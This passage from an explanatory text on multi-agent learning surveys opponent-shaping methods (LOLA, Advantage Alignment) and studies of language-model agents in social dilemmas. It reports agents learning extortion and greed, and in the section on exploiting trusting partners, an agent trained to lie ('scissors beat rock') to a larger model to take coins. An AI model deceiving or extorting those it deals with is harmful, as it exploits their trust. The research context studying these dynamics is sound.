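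If $\eta$ is 0.3, learning instead settles at $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.9$, where the row agent averages 2.35 and the column agent averages 1, the same as under mutual defection. The row agent cooperates just enough to keep its partner cooperating. This is a form of extortion, and it follows directly from the shaping agent's objective of getting as much as it can from a partner that learns.

If both agents receive the summed reward, agent 1 doesn't have to use shaping to give its partner a reason to cooperate, because both are already trying to increase the same value. That value is $2 + y + xy$, which never falls when $x$ or $y$ rises, so two naive learners reach full cooperation without shaping. The LOLA update still has its second term, which is proportional to the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla_{\theta_2}V\rVert^2$ when $V_1 = V_2 = V$. This term leads agent 1 towards policies that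 let its partner improve faster, which can change how quickly the agents learn and perhaps which equilibrium they reach.

### From tit-for-tat to a trade in advantages

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with policies that remember one round. Each reward below is their published figure plus 3, to match the payoffs used here. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 per round, almost the same as constant defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. These agents could calculate their values exactly. When LOLA agents instead had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, their average fell to 1.83.

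The researchers also asked whether an agent would have an incentive to switch learning rules. The table lists the row learner's average reward first. A second-order learner assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner | Second-order partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 | 1.54, 1.54 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 | 1.86, 1.83 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against every partner in the table. An owner who cares only about their own agent's payoff would therefore choose it. A second-order learner gets 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 1.96 another LOLA agent gets, so looking further ahead didn't help in this test. Foerster and colleagues left open whether a more thorough search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

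LOLA was less reliable in the Coin Game, a grid world where an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is the other agent's colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, but only about 60% were when the agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

If two agents both play tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5 instead of 2. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that more forgiving versions can do better because they stop a single defection from setting off a cycle of retaliation.

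LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA's extra term can also push agents away from stable outcomes where they would otherwise stay. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempted repairs, including one that combines LOLA with a method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

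Another approach lets the agent discover how its partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, treat a long series of games against a learning partner as one task. The shaping agent remembers earlier games, so it can see how its partner changes, and it maximises its total reward over the series. If all its partners are naive learners, their learning rules are part of the environment, and the shaping agent faces a POMDP.

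The main difficulty is working out which actions influenced the partner. A naive learner usually updates its policy after a whole batch of games, so one action in one game barely affects the update, but the update affects every game in the next batch. Meulemans and colleagues' method credits each action with its effect on all those later games, without knowing the partner's policy or learning rule. They report that agents trained this way learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, including one where cooperation required coordinated sequences of actions.

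Advantage Alignment, from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, is simpler to compute. An agent's advantage $A^i_t$ is how much better the joint action at step $t$ is for agent $i$ than what the agent expected in that state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

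$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, with more weight on recent steps. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the other agent favours higher-value actions.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. If the sum of agent 1's past advantages is 1, the formula gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.8$, so agent 1 becomes more likely to take the action. If the sum is −1, the formula gives −2.8, so agent 1 becomes less likely to take it. Agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the Coin Game they cooperated with each other without being exploited by agents that always defected.

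Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two agents' advantages, and that their own extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which avoids the instability found in LOLA. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't push agents away from it once they are exactly there.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which adds the other agents' advantages together. The sum of past advantages is the same for all of them, so if one partner has cheated and another hasn't, the formula by itself makes the agent equally ready to reward or punish both.

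### Language models that learn to be greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the habits language models learn from human text keep them from defecting. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, with each agent maximising its own reward against a copy of itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the actions were called A and B to hide which game it was, every model's reward started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. All the models also ended up greedy in the other two games.

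One of these games, Trust-and-Split, also tests communication. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. The agents exchange messages, and then each states how many coins it wants. If the claims add up to more than ten, the agents share the coins in proportion to their claims.

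The best joint policy is to report hands honestly and give all the coins to the agent with the winning hand. That agent gets 100 and the other gets 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The greedy models reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins. Their honesty was not evidence of cooperation, because neither used the information to help the other.

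Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in three ways: on the agent's own reward, on the sum of both agents' rewards, and with Advantage Alignment. They then froze the trained policies and paired them with each other. The table gives the row agent's average reward per round over eight training runs.

| Trained on | Partner: own reward | Partner: summed reward | Partner: Advantage Alignment |
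|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Summed reward** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The second row directly tests whether training on a shared reward prepares agents for partners with other interests. The summed-reward agents got almost the maximum of 50 with each other, but 17.5 with agents trained on their own reward, which is less than the 27.5 that two greedy agents get. An agent that claimed everything with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one would still average 25 against a partner that always claimed everything. The score of 17.5 therefore suggests that the summed-reward agents also gave up coins that they valued more than their partners did. Their partners in training had always wanted the same total, so the agents had no need to learn when to refuse.

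Because this test changes the partner but not the game, it doesn't settle whether agents trained on a purely cooperative task, such as Hanabi, would behave well in a task with mixed motives.

We can also read the table as a game between two owners who each choose a training method. If one owner chooses Advantage Alignment, the other's best choice is also Advantage Alignment, which scores 41.6 rather than 37.1 or 30.0. But if one owner trains an agent on its own reward, the other does best to do the same, scoring 27.5. The game resembles a stag hunt, with one good equilibrium and one bad one. The good equilibrium is less certain than it looks from the averages, because results with Advantage Alignment varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.5 when two such agents played each other.

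That variation partly reflects failures, as two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy behaviour. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed outputs. Like Nash-Q, Advantage Alignment needs information about every agent during training, in this case their advantages, but the finished agents don't need it.

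### Exploiting a partner that trusts too much

Scores against fixed partners are weak evidence of how an agent will do against a partner that can look for weaknesses, so Piche and colleagues trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a partner that didn't change. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from 2025 run with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to cheat. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had a similar result. Newer models, or the same models with more time to reason, might be harder to fool.

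A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because greed didn't increase its reward. In one transcript, the Advantage Alignment agent responded to its partner's greedy claim by making one too, then went back to sharing once the partner did.

The same agents cooperate because it increases their own reward, and they took more when their partners never retaliated. In a version of the game without messages, where agents divide several kinds of item, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 against unconditional cooperators, who got 102.7. They averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum.

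Instructions can replace training only in the simplest game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Models that Piche and colleagues prompted to reciprocate did so in that game, but they didn't cooperate robustly in the two division games.

Shaping can also lead a partner towards better or worse outcomes, depending on the shaping agent's payoffs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that learn to influence how others learn. Piche and colleagues summarise its main result as steering opponents into outcomes that the shaping agent can exploit. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the shaping agent's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. It then guided the pair towards mutually beneficial outcomes, but its incentive to cooperate came from the researchers' change, not from the ability to shape. Shaping also helped agents coordinate in a repeated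 stag hunt.

### Cooperation from a varied set of partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents learned to cooperate without any special shaping rule. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they had and had to infer this from the partner's moves.

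Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms tested. One is a standard policy-gradient method. The other trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, simulates what would follow each action, and makes actions with higher predicted rewards more likely.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. Without the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when they played with the fixed strategies but were told at the start of each game who their partner was. Varied partners were therefore not enough for cooperation, because the agents also had to infer during the game what each partner was like.

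Their explanation builds on earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues and has three steps, which they tested separately:

1. An agent that meets many unknown strategies learns to identify its partner and adapt within a single game, without changing its network. This is called in-context learning.
2. Such an agent can be exploited, because a partner can influence how it adapts. When Weis and colleagues fixed one of these agents and trained another against it, the second learned to extort the first.
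3. When two extorting agents met, each pressed the other to cooperate more. Cooperation rose within games, and further training then reinforced it.

The row agent in the simplified game above illustrates the second step. By returning cooperation just over half the time, it can get a learning partner to always cooperate. The row agent then receives a payoff of almost 2.5, while its partner receives barely more than 1. If both agents try this, each has to cooperate more often to get any cooperation from the other.

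The extorting agent averaged about 1.9 per round under the prediction-based algorithm and about 2.25 under the standard one, with 1 added to each average to match the payoffs used here. The second average is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the third step, agents using the standard algorithm at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed.

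Weis and colleagues suggest that this could be a practical route to cooperation between large AI models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. The evidence so far comes from small networks playing one two-agent game. The language models that Piche and colleagues tested could also learn in context, but training on their own rewards made them greedy. This is consistent with the 2026 results, because the language models trained against copies of themselves. Adding older copies as partners didn't help unless the researchers also used Advantage Alignment. If Weis and colleagues are right, older versions of the same agent are too similar to provide the variety the method needs.

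### Testing agents with strangers

A deployed agent will meet partners its designers never saw. Du and colleagues write that such an agent has to cooperate with partners who reciprocate, resist those who try to exploit it, and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. The zero-shot coordination tests described earlier cover only adapting to unfamiliar conventions, because everyone in them wants the same outcome.

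Melting Pot, a benchmark that DeepMind released in 2021, also tests agents in mixed-motive games. Each test pairs an environment, called the substrate, with a background population of pretrained agents. The agents under test can practise in the substrate but meet the background population only during the test. Their score is their average reward, not counting the background agents' rewards. The tested agents are the majority in some tests and a minority in others. Duque and colleagues reported that Advantage Alignment achieved the best results to date in one of the benchmark's environments, a version of the Commons Harvest game described earlier.

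The Concordia contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applied a similar idea to language-model agents. The agents dealt with unfamiliar characters in situations described in text, such as haggling over a price. *SocialJax* (2025) is an evaluation suite for sequential social dilemmas.

A high score in such tests can have several causes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defects gets 3 per round from a background population that always cooperates, while a cooperative agent gets 2, so the defector scores higher if only the tested agents' rewards count. The whole group's total reward can also be misleading. It can be high because resources are plentiful and nobody is tempted to defect, as in Gathering with fast-growing apples, or because the agents cooperate unconditionally and have never met an agent that would exploit them. The total also doesn't show how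 the agents divide the reward.

The Trust-and-Split results show how much the choice of measure matters. The table below ranks the three training methods by different measures, all calculated from the averages that Piche and colleagues report.

| Measure | Own reward | Summed reward | Advantage Alignment | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for two agents of the same kind | 55.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | Summed reward |
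| Own score with summed-reward partners | 50.6 | 49.9 | 44.9 | Own reward |
| Own score averaged over all three partners | 36.0 | 34.8 | 37.6 | Advantage Alignment |

The agents that greedy partners exploit most easily would score highest in a test based on group reward, and the greedy agents would score highest if all their partners were trusting. Advantage Alignment comes first when all three kinds of partner count equally, but only by 1.6 points, and the greedy agents would lead again in a population with more greedy or more trusting agents.
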